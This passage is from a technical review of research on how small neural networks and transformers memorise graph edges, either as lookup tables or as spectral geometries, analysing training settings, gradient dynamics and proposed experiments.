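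This doesn't prove that a symmetric graph will produce a geometry. One-hot codes also meet the condition, since every code has the same similarity to all the others, but they give every wave equal strength. Symmetry determines which waves are available but doesn't make the slow ones stronger. The months also have an advantage over the nodes of a ring, because text pairs distant months as well as adjacent ones, while edge training pairs only neighbouring nodes.

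Reddy and colleagues ran an experiment that tests their account more directly. Before any rewiring, their small-world graph is a regular lattice, a ring in which each node has edges to the two nearest nodes on either side. The lattice has 120 symmetries (60 rotations and 60 reflections), the same number as a plain ring with edges both ways. The lattice scored 0.56 and the plain ring scored 0.15, so symmetry can't explain the difference.

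Redirecting 10% of the lattice's edges left only the trivial symmetry, in which every node stays in place, and the score rose to 0.64. With 20% redirected, it was 0.66. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that symmetry had been suppressing the geometry. But the rise is no more than about one standard deviation of the lattice scores (0.10). Rewiring also creates shortcuts, so the scores before and after it are based on ranking different sets of distances.

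A better explanation for the gap between the ring and the lattice is that adjacent nodes on the lattice share answers. They have one or two neighbours in common, whereas adjacent nodes on a plain ring have none. If final-layer vectors were similar only to the extent that their answers overlapped, the lattice would score about 0.35 if the remaining pairs were in random order and 0.59 if they were exactly tied. The plain ring would score 0.09 and 0.29. Both measured scores fall within these ranges, so both are compatible with a lookup table. The lattice networks may still have had some geometry, since their score is near the top of its range.

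Alternating patterns are also weaker relative to slow waves on the lattice than on the plain ring. On the ring of 60 nodes, the strongest alternating pattern has an eigenvalue of −2, about the same size as the slowest wave's 1.99. On the lattice, the most negative eigenvalue is about −2.2 and the slowest wave's is 3.9. If a network stored both graphs by their eigenvectors, the geometry would therefore be much more visible on the lattice.

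Reddy and colleagues recognise that the graph's symmetries do not fully explain the scores. A one-way chain has only the trivial symmetry but scores as low as the ring. They say that the task itself can also make nodes interchangeable, and measure this by the entropy of the correct answers, which is higher when a node has more possible successors. This entropy is zero for one-way rings and chains, 0.63 for the 3-regular graph and 1.37 for the small-world graph. Entropy alone does not predict the scores either. A ring with edges in both directions has an entropy of 0.69, slightly above that of the one-way 3-regular graph, but less than half that graph's score.

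The idea of interchangeability through the task is right in one important case, when a network with separate input and output tables learns a one-way chain from A to B to C. The edge from A to B uses A's input vector and B's output vector, and the edge from B to C uses B's input vector and C's output vector. Nothing identifies B's two vectors as belonging to the same node, so the chain is just a list of unrelated pairs. Shuffling the pairs would give an equally good solution, and no training method could recover the order from them.

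Tied embeddings remove this problem because B has one vector, used both as the answer to A and as the input for C. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tied their embeddings, and their small transformer still formed a geometry when trained on edges in only one direction.

### How training settings change the result on one small ring

The same graph can produce either kind of storage. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained their linear network, TinyNN, with a width of 512 on the 15-node ring. They varied the training settings but kept every run at 10,000 steps. The starting scale in the table is the standard deviation of the random initial embedding values.

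| Starting scale | Learning rate | Regularisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometry with zigzags, margin 7.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup table, margin −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | More geometric, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | More geometric, with zigzags |

The small starting scale is almost certainly 0.02, the value given in the paper's set-up section and in the captions for these runs, although one sentence in the paper gives it as 0.2.

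The first row shows that a geometry can form without regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage large or fragile weights. A shortage of dimensions isn't necessary either, since the network had 512 for 15 nodes.

The second and third rows differ only in the scale of the initial codes. At the same low learning rate, small codes produced a weak geometry, while large ones stayed nearly orthogonal.

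The likely reason is how far training can move the codes from where they started. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each number by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a rate of 0.0001, moving a number by 0.02 takes about 200 steps, but moving it by 1 takes the whole run. Large random codes are also nearly orthogonal from the start and work well as keys for a lookup table, so the middle layer can fit the edges before the codes have moved much.

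Dividing the learning rate by the starting scale gives a rough way to compare the unregularised runs. The ratio is 0.0001 for the lookup table, 0.005 for the weak geometry, 0.1 for the fourth row and 0.5 for the run with a margin of 7.87. The ratio also seems to have an upper limit. In separate TinyNN runs on all four small graphs, a geometry appeared after about 200 steps at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01, but 0.1 was too high for one to form, which is a ratio of 5 if those runs used the usual small starting scale. This pattern comes from a handful of runs on tiny graphs, so it may not hold for larger networks.

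Weight decay helps by removing nearly all of the random initial values, so the final weights come mostly from training. With a decay of 10 and a learning rate of 0.0001, AdamW multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step before adding the update computed from the data. Even if the learning rate falls to zero over the run, less than 1% of each initial value remains at the end.

The evidence is weaker for dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. The dropout run also used a learning rate ten times as high as the run that produced the lookup table, and a higher learning rate favours a geometry by itself. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe dropout's effect as less pronounced than weight decay's.

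### Comparing the two set-ups

The training settings matter for the conflict because Reddy and colleagues do not report their starting scale or whether they tied the embeddings.

| | Noroozizadeh and colleagues, TinyNN | Reddy and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 15 nodes | 60 nodes |
| Depth and width | One linear middle layer, width 512 | Eight transformer layers, width 128 |
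| Layer measured | Token embeddings | Final layer, with scores for all layers in an appendix |
| Starting scale | 0.02, or 1 in some runs | Not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.01, varied from 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | Off, or 10 in one run | 0.1 |
| Input and output tables | Tied | Not stated |
| Edge direction | Both | One, with both in a separate version |
| Measure | Cosine similarity, eigenvector projections, geometric margin | Straight-line distance against hops |
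| Recall required | All neighbours | One neighbour, with a separate check for all |

The networks trained on edges in both directions scored only 0.15 on the ring even though they had stored all of it, so poor recall does not explain the low score. Reddy and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring answers were exactly the node's neighbours, and the networks made almost no errors. That check lists two neighbours per node for rings and chains, so it must refer to these networks.

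Graph size is an unlikely cause too, since a one-way ring of 16 nodes also scored about zero. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the model with one linear layer had no visible geometry on the one-way chain. But that model may have had separate tables, in which case its failure was inevitable, so depth could still matter in a tied network.

Edge direction and separate input and output embedding tables could together explain all the near-zero scores. Reddy and colleagues say they used GPT-2-style transformers, which normally share one table for input and output, but a version built from standard components may not. We can't tell from the parameter count of 1.5 to 1.7 million, because a second table for 60 nodes would add fewer than 8,000 parameters.

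The score of 0.15 for the ring with edges both ways needs another explanation, which may well be the choice of measure. A distance test can miss a geometry that contains zigzags. For example, suppose the embeddings keep all the ring's eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. These embeddings store the ring geometrically, but on 60 nodes their rank correlation would be only about 0.05.

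Starting scale is the other strong candidate. Reddy and colleagues used PyTorch, where the starting scale for an embedding table is usually 1. If they kept that scale, the ratio of their learning rate to the starting scale would be 0.001, which is between the ratios that gave a lookup table and a weak geometry in TinyNN. With a starting scale of 0.02, the ratio would be 0.05, and a geometry would be more likely.

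The trained embeddings don't show whether training started from small random values or from random values with a scale of 1. On the one-way ring, neighbours' token embeddings ended up about 1.26 apart. With small initial values, they would have started about 0.32 apart and moved further apart. With a scale of 1, they would have started about 16 apart, and weight decay alone could have reduced that distance to about 2.

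### Runs that could settle the conflict

The easiest check is to compute the rank correlation for the TinyNN run with a margin of 7.87. That network stores its ring geometrically, so a low correlation would show that much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

Separating the effects of starting scale and tying would require new training runs. These could use the eight-layer transformer, trained on edges in both directions with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1. Four runs would cover starting scales of 0.02 and 1, each with tied and with separate tables. The code for the Noroozizadeh paper already has options for ring graphs, edge direction, the number of layers and the starting values.

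The ring should have 61 nodes instead of 60, because an odd ring avoids an alignment problem. On an even ring, even-numbered nodes have only odd-numbered neighbours, and vice versa. With separate tables, even-numbered inputs therefore share answers only with each other, and nothing determines how the even and odd halves of the ring should line up.

Each network's token embeddings and later layers should then be projected onto the ring's eigenvectors, and the rank correlation should be computed for each network. If the projections are concentrated on the slow waves only in the networks with small initial codes, starting scale explains the conflict. If this happens only in the tied networks, tying explains it. If it happens in all four networks but their rank correlations are low, the distance test missed the geometry. If it happens in none, the next step is to reduce the depth to one layer.

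## Why training produces a geometry

Small starting codes, weight decay and tied tables all seem to favour a geometry, but they do not explain why training builds one when a lookup table would fit the edges just as well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this the memorisation puzzle. They reject four explanations that researchers often give for structured representations in other tasks, though their evidence is stronger against some than others.

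### Training on longer paths

Path examples weren't necessary for the geometry to form, although networks often develop structured embeddings on tasks with several steps, such as arithmetic or finding a route. A similar geometry formed when the networks trained only on edges, both on the large path-star graphs and on the four tiny graphs. Edge training alone also prepared a transformer to find unseen paths, at least briefly.

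Path examples could still strengthen a geometry, but longer training sequences don't guarantee one. When Reddy and colleagues trained networks on walks of eight nodes, rings and chains scored about zero. Each node in a walk depends only on the one before it, so predicting the next node never requires information from more than one hop away.

### Lack of room for a table

The need to compress a graph into too few weights or dimensions does not explain the geometry on the tiny graphs. The same architectures learned every edge with frozen embeddings, and the linear network TinyNN formed a geometry with far more dimensions than nodes and no regularisation. TinyNN could also store graphs either associatively or geometrically at smaller widths (32 for the path-star graph and the grid, 16 for the irregular graph), although it then took longer to learn the table.

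The evidence is weaker for the graph with 10,000 arms. A 12-layer transformer has room for most of its edges, but frozen tied codes of width 384 can't exactly represent the root's 10,000 neighbours. A shortage of room may therefore partly explain the geometry there, and it may also affect smaller graphs somewhat. Reddy and colleagues found that rank correlation dropped in wider networks on 3-regular graphs, which would make sense if spare dimensions made a table easier to use.

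### Whether a table is slower to learn

Gradient descent often finds simple patterns before it memorises exceptions, so a geometry might win because training reaches it first. The timings suggest the opposite. With frozen embeddings and a learning rate of 0.1, a TinyNN of width 512 ranked every node's neighbours highest after two steps on all four tiny graphs. With trainable embeddings, the geometry took about 200 steps to appear at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01. (The main text of the paper gives 100 steps.)

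The table is quick to learn because the training examples contain its entries almost directly. The first gradient step on the middle matrix adds up the outer products for the edges in the data, and that sum is nearly the whole table. A geometry, by contrast, requires information that no single edge contains.

These timings come from separate runs at different learning rates, and 0.1 was too high for a geometry to form. A rough calculation suggests that the table would still form within a step or two at a lower rate, such as 0.01. Suppose TinyNN starts at its usual scale of 0.02 and trains with AdamW, whose first update changes most weights by about the learning rate. On the ring of 15 nodes, one step then raises the neighbours' scores above the others by about 16 times the learning rate, or 0.16, while the random starting scores vary by only about 0.004.

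Width probably matters more. At a width of 32, the frozen network needed about 500 steps on the path-star graph and the grid, so the two-step result applies only to wide networks.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues think networks typically store a graph as a table first and reorganise it later. They cite studies in which transformers learned individual facts long before they could combine them. This evidence is indirect, and a better test would track edge recall and the embeddings' eigenvector projections during a single run.

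There is some theoretical support for a delay. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. Under the paper's assumptions, the time to fit the data to within a small error ε grows with log(1/ε), while the time for the internal representation to settle grows as a power of 1/ε. Making ε ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed amount to the fitting time but multiplies the settling time by a fixed factor. *Context Staircase* (2026) describes a similar progression in networks that learn addition from small starting weights. Their token embeddings first reflect simple statistics of the correct answers and later more complex ones.

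So difficulty in finding a table doesn't explain why training produces a geometry instead. Ranking the neighbours highest doesn't minimise the loss either, so gradient descent keeps changing every trainable weight, including the embeddings. Why those changes should produce a map of the graph remains unexplained.

Training doesn't always produce a geometry, even when it runs for a long time. Reddy and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs in batches of 32. A one-way ring of 60 nodes has 60 training examples, which make two batches per epoch, so their network received about 20,000 updates, 100 times as many as TinyNN needed to form a geometry.

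### Whether a geometry is more compact

Training might also favour a geometry because it is a shorter description of the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare how many bits each kind of storage needs and the size of its weights. On sparse graphs, which have about as many edges as nodes, they find no clear advantage for a geometry.

The path-star graph with 10,000 arms of six nodes has 50,001 nodes and 50,000 edges. A lookup table has to store one node's identity for each edge. Picking out one of 50,001 nodes takes log₂ 50,001, or about 15.6 bits, so the table needs about 780,000 bits.

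To estimate how many bits the geometry needs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues give each of the *d* arms its own direction and mark ℓ positions along it. They then squeeze the *d* directions into about log *d* dimensions, which is possible if the directions can overlap slightly. Each node needs about log ℓ bits per dimension, so the total number of bits is about the number of nodes times log *d* times log ℓ.

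| Path-star graph, 10,000 arms of six nodes | Lookup table | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Cost grows with | Number of edges | Number of nodes |
| Calculation in bits | 50,000 × 15.6 | 50,001 × 13.3 × 2.6 |
| Total bits | About 780,000 | About 1.7 million, ignoring constants |
| Norm of the weights | √50,000 ≈ 224 | √50,001 ≈ 224 |

Storing each edge in both directions doubles the table to about 1.56 million bits, which nearly closes the gap. The geometric figure also depends on the coding scheme. Labeling each node with its arm number and its position on the arm instead requires 50,000 labels of about 15.6 bits each, so the total is again about 780,000 bits. These labels are also enough to compute the distance between any two nodes.

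A real network uses far more bits than either figure. At a width of 384 and 32 bits per number, its embedding table alone takes up about 614 million bits. The bit counts show that a geometry need not take fewer bits, but they are little help in predicting which solution gradient descent will reach.

The norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is more relevant because weight decay penalises large weights. With one-hot codes, the table's middle matrix contains a 1 for each edge, so its norm is √50,000, or about 224. In the geometry, the dot product of neighbouring nodes' embeddings must be about 1, so each embedding needs a length of about 1 and the norm is √50,001, which is almost the same. Storing both directions of each edge raises the table's norm to about 316.

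This comparison leaves out the norm of the table's codes, which also counts when the codes are trainable. Including it changes the result on the six-node ring. Suppose every neighbour must outscore every other node by at least 1. With one-hot codes, the squared entries of the codes and the middle matrix add up to at least 12.5. The total can be as low as 10.8 for the circle with the alternating coordinate, and 9.9 for an arrangement that uses the two-wave and alternating patterns without the circle. A preference for small weights could therefore reduce the number of patterns without keeping the slow ones that map the ring.

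Dense graphs are different because they have far more edges than nodes. If each of the 50,001 nodes had 1,000 neighbours, there would be about 25 million edges, and the table would need about 390 million bits. If the extra edges followed a pattern, such as joining every pair of nodes within a certain distance, a geometry might not need to grow at all, and compactness could be a good explanation for why training produces one. If the extra edges were random, an accurate geometry would need many more dimensions.

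Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not rule out subtler kinds of simplicity. For example, training might favour solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and geometries might have this property more often than tables.

### A model without a middle layer

Noroozizadeh and colleagues then set aside the competition with a table and ask how training on edges can produce a geometry. Their Node2Vec-style model trains only on single edges, whereas Node2Vec usually trains on random walks. Its embedding table **V** has a row **v**ᵢ for each node *i*, and the score for node *j* given node *i* is **v**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ.

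To see how training changes **V**, let **A** be the adjacency matrix, **D** the diagonal matrix of each node's number of neighbours, and **P** the matrix of the model's current probabilities. Each row of **D**⁻¹**A** contains the correct probabilities for one input node. As in the frozen network, gradient descent changes each score in proportion to the correct probability minus the current one, which is the matching entry of **D**⁻¹**A** − **P**.

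The vector **v**ᵢ affects the scores in two ways, because node *i* is both an input and a possible answer. When *i* is the input, the score for *j* depends on **v**ᵢ at a rate of **v**ⱼ. The same is true of the score for *i* when *j* is the input. Adding the two effects gives

Δ**v**ᵢ = η Σⱼ [(**D**⁻¹**A** − **P**)ᵢⱼ + (**D**⁻¹**A** − **P**)ⱼᵢ] **v**ⱼ,

where η is the step size. For the whole table, this becomes

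Δ**V** = η**CV**, with **C** = (**D**⁻¹**A** − **P**) + (**D**⁻¹**A** − **P**)ᵀ.

During training, each node's vector moves towards the vectors of nodes that the model links to it too weakly and away from those that the model links to it too strongly. The vector also shrinks, because the model gives every node some probability of being its own neighbour and the data contain no self-edges.

If a pattern is an eigenvector of **C** with eigenvalue *c*, one step multiplies the amount of that pattern in **V** by 1 + η*c*. The pattern grows if *c* is positive, fades if *c* is negative and stays the same if *c* is zero. On the six-node ring, the eigenvalues can be worked out exactly:

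| Pattern around the ring | *c* with long random starting vectors | *c* with starting vectors near zero | *c* when learning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One wave (the circle) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Two waves | −3 | −1 | −1.28 |
| Alternating plus and minus | −4 | −2 | −2.10 |

### How the weaker patterns disappear

Noroozizadeh and colleagues assume that the vectors start out long and nearly orthogonal. At first, the model therefore gives almost all the probability to the input node itself, so **P** is close to the identity matrix and **C** is close to the negative graph Laplacian. Every pattern except the flat one fades, but the slow patterns fade least. As the vectors become less orthogonal, the model gives less probability to the input node, and the eigenvalues of **C** rise towards zero. The eigenvalues for the slow patterns reach zero first, so these patterns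 stop fading while the others continue to shrink. Eventually **CV** is zero and learning stops.

If the starting vectors are close to zero, **P** gives every node about the same probability. On the six-node ring, the circle therefore grows from the start while the two-wave and alternating patterns fade. In both cases, training ends with a circle whose squared radius is about 1.16. With η = 0.01 and the final value of *c*, 1,000 more steps would shrink any remaining two-wave pattern to about three millionths of its size.

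For this ring, the circle is provably the best arrangement the model can reach. The loss is a convex function of the score matrix **VVᵀ**, so any local minimum is also a global one. Tied embeddings prevent the score matrix from having negative eigenvalues. Under that restriction, an arrangement has the lowest possible loss if **CV** is zero and **C** has no positive eigenvalues. The last column of the table shows that the circle satisfies both conditions.

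The ring of 15 nodes shows why extra dimensions remain unused even when they could help at first. When the starting vectors are near zero, the two-wave pattern has an eigenvalue of +1.34, so it grows along with the circle. Once the circle reaches its final size, the two-wave pattern has an eigenvalue of about −0.06, so it slowly fades. The faster waves have more negative eigenvalues. A plain circle is again the best arrangement, however wide the table is.

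A pattern reduces the loss only if it raises the neighbours' scores by more than the average change across all nodes, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each node. That average includes the input node, whose score every pattern raises in this model. As a result, patterns that would help a lookup table separate neighbours from other nodes increase the loss overall.

### What is proved and what is observed

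Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the model on their four tiny graphs for 2,000 steps without regularisation, using a width of 100, far more than the number of nodes. After training, the embeddings of the ring and the grid had only two dimensions. On all the graphs, the embeddings weighted the leading patterns more heavily than the graph's own eigenvalues do.

The model had room for purely local codes, which need one dimension per edge, or 15 for the ring and 24 for the grid, because its width was 100. But on the six-node ring, the loss of such codes is about 1.70 at their best size, compared with 1.52 for the circle. At least on that ring, then, the loss itself favors a global arrangement over a local one.

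Noroozizadeh and colleagues prove the update rule for **V** but not the rest of their account. Their argument depends on the observation that the eigenvectors of **P** + **P**ᵀ stay close to those of **VVᵀ** throughout training. Proving this is difficult because the conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear and is applied to each row separately. They also assume that all nodes have roughly the same number of neighbours and all embeddings have about the same length. The calculations for the rings avoid these gaps because a ring looks the same from every node.

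In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments on irregular graphs, the eigenvalue of the nearly flat pattern was slightly above zero. They expect that this pattern would eventually dominate, so training might have to stop before it gave all the nodes nearly the same embedding.

### Earlier theories of spectral bias

Researchers had already found that simple embedding models favour leading eigenvectors, but their explanations usually relied on something that removed the weaker ones.

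Word2vec learns word embeddings from nearby words in text. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that a common version of its training makes dot products of embeddings approximate pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes this result as a factorisation of a word co-occurrence matrix. A wide enough model could reproduce the whole matrix, so the embeddings must be narrow to keep only its leading patterns. For single edges, an exact factorisation is impossible because the matrix entry for two nodes that never appear together is minus infinity.

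Some analyses derive global structure from multi-hop training. DeepWalk, for example, learns to predict nodes that appear several steps apart on a random walk, so its training data already contain information about nodes that do not share an edge.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues took another approach in papers from 2014 and 2019. They analysed two-layer linear networks that train with squared error, the square of the difference between each score and its target. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, set out the resulting equations. With suitable starting weights, each pattern develops independently. If its target strength is *s* and its current strength is *a*, then

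d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

Strong patterns therefore develop first, and stopping training early leaves only those patterns. Training to the end reproduces the full adjacency matrix, so the scores contain no information about distant nodes.

Early stopping would not isolate the circle on the six-node ring if the input and output tables were separate. Such a network can represent negative eigenvalues, so the order in which patterns develop would depend only on the size of their eigenvalues. The flat and alternating patterns, with eigenvalues of size 2, would develop first. The circle and the two-wave patterns all have eigenvalues of size 1, so they would develop together.

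The order in which the patterns develop also depends on the loss. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, a weighted squared error made them all develop at the same time.

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada et al., 2025) also relies on squared error and early stopping. In its account, longer training adds the weaker patterns, whereas in the tied cross-entropy model it removes them.

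Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), which studies two-hop questions, those that combine two facts. They treat training as filling in a table of answers from the entries in the data. Many completed tables fit those entries. When a network keeps two of its attention matrices separate instead of merging them into one, gradient descent tends to produce a table with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), and this can supply the missing answers.

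Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that edge training has no missing entries, since the data cover every edge and the network only has to store them. This weakens the nuclear-norm explanation for their results but doesn't rule it out. Many different score matrices can rank the same neighbours highest, so a preference for a small nuclear norm could still affect which one the network learns.

### Separate tables and extra depth

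Cross-entropy doesn't always produce a few leading patterns. Garrod and colleagues studied a two-layer model with separate input and output tables, in which each input has one correct answer. They proved that when the number of classes is a power of two, training from certain starting weights makes the vectors for different classes equally far apart, so they use as many dimensions as the classes allow.

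A one-way ring is a problem of this kind if the tables are separate, because each node has exactly one successor and no two nodes share a successor. The theory then predicts that all pairs of nodes will be equally far apart, however many hops separate them. Reddy and colleagues found something close to this on their one-way ring, though their networks had eight layers and may have used tied tables.

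When inputs have several correct answers, separate tables can produce low-rank structure. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Zhao and colleagues. When embeddings are freely trainable, a low-rank part of the scores comes to dominate, and this part depends only on which tokens can follow a given context. The weights in their model grow forever because separate tables let the probability of every wrong answer approach zero, which takes ever larger scores. The tied model on a ring instead settles at a finite size, because larger vectors would eventually give the input node too much probability.

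Depth also favours low rank. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, extended the earlier model with more weight matrices. They compared solutions by how far each one separates the correct answer from the others for a given total weight norm. They proved that equally spaced vectors are no longer the best solution by this measure when there are two matrices after the input table and at least six classes.

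A product of matrices keeps more of its size when the matrices concentrate on a few directions. If each normalised matrix has *r* equally strong directions, the norm of the final scores is *r*^(−*L*/2), where *L* is the number of matrices after the input table. Fewer directions therefore produce larger scores, and the advantage grows exponentially with depth, but they also leave the classes closer together in angle.

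Depth also changes how patterns grow early in training. Garrod and colleagues found that a pattern of small strength *a* grows at a rate of about *a*^(2*L*/(*L*+1)). With *L* = 2, a pattern that starts twice as strong as another has a percentage growth rate about 26% higher, so the gap between them widens. Large random networks counteract this because their patterns start with nearly equal strength. In image classifiers, the researchers found that adding layers to the final part of the network lowered the rank of its scores, while widening those layers generally raised it.

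This theory might help explain why deeper networks concentrate on a few patterns, but it doesn't explain why those patterns would map a graph. In the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement among those the theory considers is a circle of equally spaced points. The classes in its model have no relationships with each other, so their order around the circle is arbitrary. A low-rank circle of this kind would look like a ring when plotted, but the positions of its points would not show which nodes are close in the graph.

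### Why a deeper network needs another explanation

The Node2Vec-style model shows that single edges contain enough information for training to produce a global geometry. It can't show why training produces a geometry rather than a lookup table, because it has no middle matrix that could store a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The exceptions are special cases, such as the purely local codes.

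Adding a middle matrix also removes the restriction that made the circle the best solution. Because the matrix can have negative eigenvalues, the loss on the six-node ring can approach its minimum with either a lookup table or the circle plus its alternating coordinate. Which of the two the model learns must therefore depend on the training dynamics.

The updates are harder to follow as well. If Φ is the embedding table, **W** is the middle matrix and **G** = **D**⁻¹**A** − **P**, the scores are Φ**W**Φᵀ and gradient descent makes the changes

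ΔΦ = η(**G**Φ**Wᵀ** + **Gᵀ**Φ**W**) and Δ**W** = ηΦᵀ**G**Φ.

Each change depends on both Φ and **W**. In the simpler model, each graph pattern could grow or fade by its own factor. Here **W** can mix directions of the embedding space, so one pattern can affect how another develops. Special starting weights can keep the patterns separate, but ordinary training starts from random ones.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues still conjecture that the same spectral bias operates in deeper networks, because the geometries look similar. In transformers, it could plausibly arise through residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so part of the original embedding reaches the final comparison directly. This contributes something like the Node2Vec score from the start of training. But TinyNN forms a geometry without residual connections, so this can't be the only way one arises.

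Sharing one embedding table between input and output may also produce geometry, by making nodes with a common neighbour more similar. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that, early in the training of tied language models, the shared embeddings are shaped mostly by gradients from the output layer. If the same happens in graph networks, each node's embedding would move towards the final-layer vectors of the nodes that lead to it. On the six-node ring, A and C would both move towards the vector the network produces for B, and so become more similar even though no training example pairs them.

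When the final vectors are nearly orthogonal, the overlap between two nodes' early updates depends mainly on how many neighbours they share. The square of the adjacency matrix already contains these counts, and repeated updates could spread this information further. These updates would bring nodes two hops apart together before neighbours, which fits the zigzags in some trained embeddings. A test in TinyNN could block the output-side updates to the shared table for the first few hundred steps and check whether the geometry forms later or not at all.

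## How the two kinds of storage mix in one network

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the middle layers also interfere with the geometry through associative storage. They conjecture that a transformer stores part of a graph as a map and part as a lookup table, and that the table dilutes the map. They describe the transformer's spectral bias as "adulterated" by this associative storage.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of models on the four tiny graphs. The Node2Vec-style model, which can't store edges in an ordinary lookup table, forms the cleanest geometries. The embeddings of transformers, Mamba models and TinyNN have the same overall shapes but are rougher. They conclude that transformer memory could become much more geometric than it is now.

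The comparison only works if the Node2Vec-style model can't store a table. Purely local codes are one exception. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe another for bipartite graphs, in which each node in one group gets a one-hot code and each node in the other group gets its row of connections to the first. The grid and the path-star graph are both bipartite, but this exception doesn't undermine the comparison because the construction fails on both. It gives two nodes in the second group a positive score whenever they share a neighbour. On a ring of four nodes, the two nodes in the second group even get identical codes.

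### Other reasons for a rougher geometry

The models differ in more than their room for a table:

| | Node2Vec-style model | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Room for an ordinary table | No | Yes |
| Can give a pattern a negative weight | No | Yes |
| Embedding width | 100 | 32 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 500 to 2,000, depending on the graph |
| Directions in the 3D plots | Leading eigenvectors | Chosen by UMAP |

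The plotting methods alone could make one geometry look tidier. The cosine heatmaps avoid this problem and are also cleaner for the Node2Vec-style model, so the difference is not just an artifact of plotting.

Training time could explain some of it. The transformer trained on the ring of 15 nodes for 700 steps, and on this ring the two-wave pattern fades slowly even in the Node2Vec-style model. If the pattern faded at the rate that model shows near the end of training, with plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, about 66% of it would remain after 700 steps and about 30% after 2,000.

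Zigzags are a more serious rival explanation for the roughness. A tied Node2Vec-style model can't represent them, so its embeddings would look smoother than other models' even if those models stored no table. Adding self-edges removed most of the zigzags from TinyNN's geometry and smoothed its heatmap, even though its middle matrix could still store as large a table as before. Much of the roughness on that ring therefore seems to have come from zigzags, which count as geometric storage.

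Leftover random values could also make a geometry rougher. The Node2Vec-style model shrinks its weak patterns until they nearly vanish. A network with a middle matrix can fit the edges without doing this, which leaves traces of its random starting values in the heatmap. These traces are noise unless the middle matrix uses them to retrieve edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that transformers form worse geometries because nothing in the training setup, such as weight decay, pushes them towards better ones.

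A better comparison would use TinyNN with its middle matrix fixed as a diagonal of +1s and −1s. This network could form zigzags but could not store a table over arbitrary codes. If its embeddings were as rough as the ordinary TinyNN's, the table would not be the cause of the roughness.

### What a mixture means in the formula

The six-node ring can show both kinds of storage at work in one network. Suppose each node's embedding has eight numbers, its two coordinates on the circle followed by its one-hot code. The middle matrix leaves the coordinates alone and applies the adjacency matrix to the one-hot codes. The score is then the sum of two parts:

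| Distance | Itself | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Only the table can retrieve every edge by itself, so performance on a test of edge recall depends entirely on the table. Performance on a test of distant nodes depends entirely on the circle, because only the circle distinguishes two hops from three.

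In a trained network the two parts don't sit in separate blocks. To look for them, one can rewrite the middle matrix **W** in the embeddings' own directions, as the geometric margin does. Each direction *i* corresponds to a pattern *p*ᵢ of values over the nodes, with a length *s*ᵢ. If *M*ᵢⱼ are the entries of the rewritten matrix, the score is

*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ² *M*ᵢᵢ *p*ᵢ(*u*) *p*ᵢ(*v*) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ(*u*) *p*ⱼ(*v*).

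The first sum is the diagonal part, which only rescales or flips patterns. The second is the off-diagonal part, which links different patterns and so can act as a table.

A table over random codes needs the off-diagonal part because the codes' directions are unrelated to the graph. For *n* nodes with random orthogonal codes of equal length, the diagonal accounts for an average of 2/(*n* + 2) of the sum of the squared scores. On the ring of 15 nodes, this is about 12%.

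The division is still imperfect because it can depend on which directions one chooses. In the eight-number example, the four weaker patterns all have the same length, so any rotation of them is an equally valid set of directions. If one chooses the ring's eigenvectors, the whole table moves onto the diagonal and seems to vanish.

### Why the split is not unique

The scores alone can't determine how much of the graph is in the embeddings and how much is in the matrix. For any invertible matrix **R**,

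Φ**W**Φᵀ = (Φ**R**)(**R**⁻¹**W**(**R**⁻¹)ᵀ)(Φ**R**)ᵀ.

The right-hand side describes a network with different embeddings and a different middle matrix that gives exactly the same scores.

This freedom can make a table look like a map. We can rewrite the one-hot codes for the six-node ring in terms of the ring's eigenvectors, which changes no angles or distances. If we then multiply the coordinates along the two circle patterns by ten and divide their entries in the middle matrix by 100, every score stays the same, but the cosine similarities at one, two and three hops change from 0 to 0.49, −0.49 and −0.97. On a perfect circle, they would be 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

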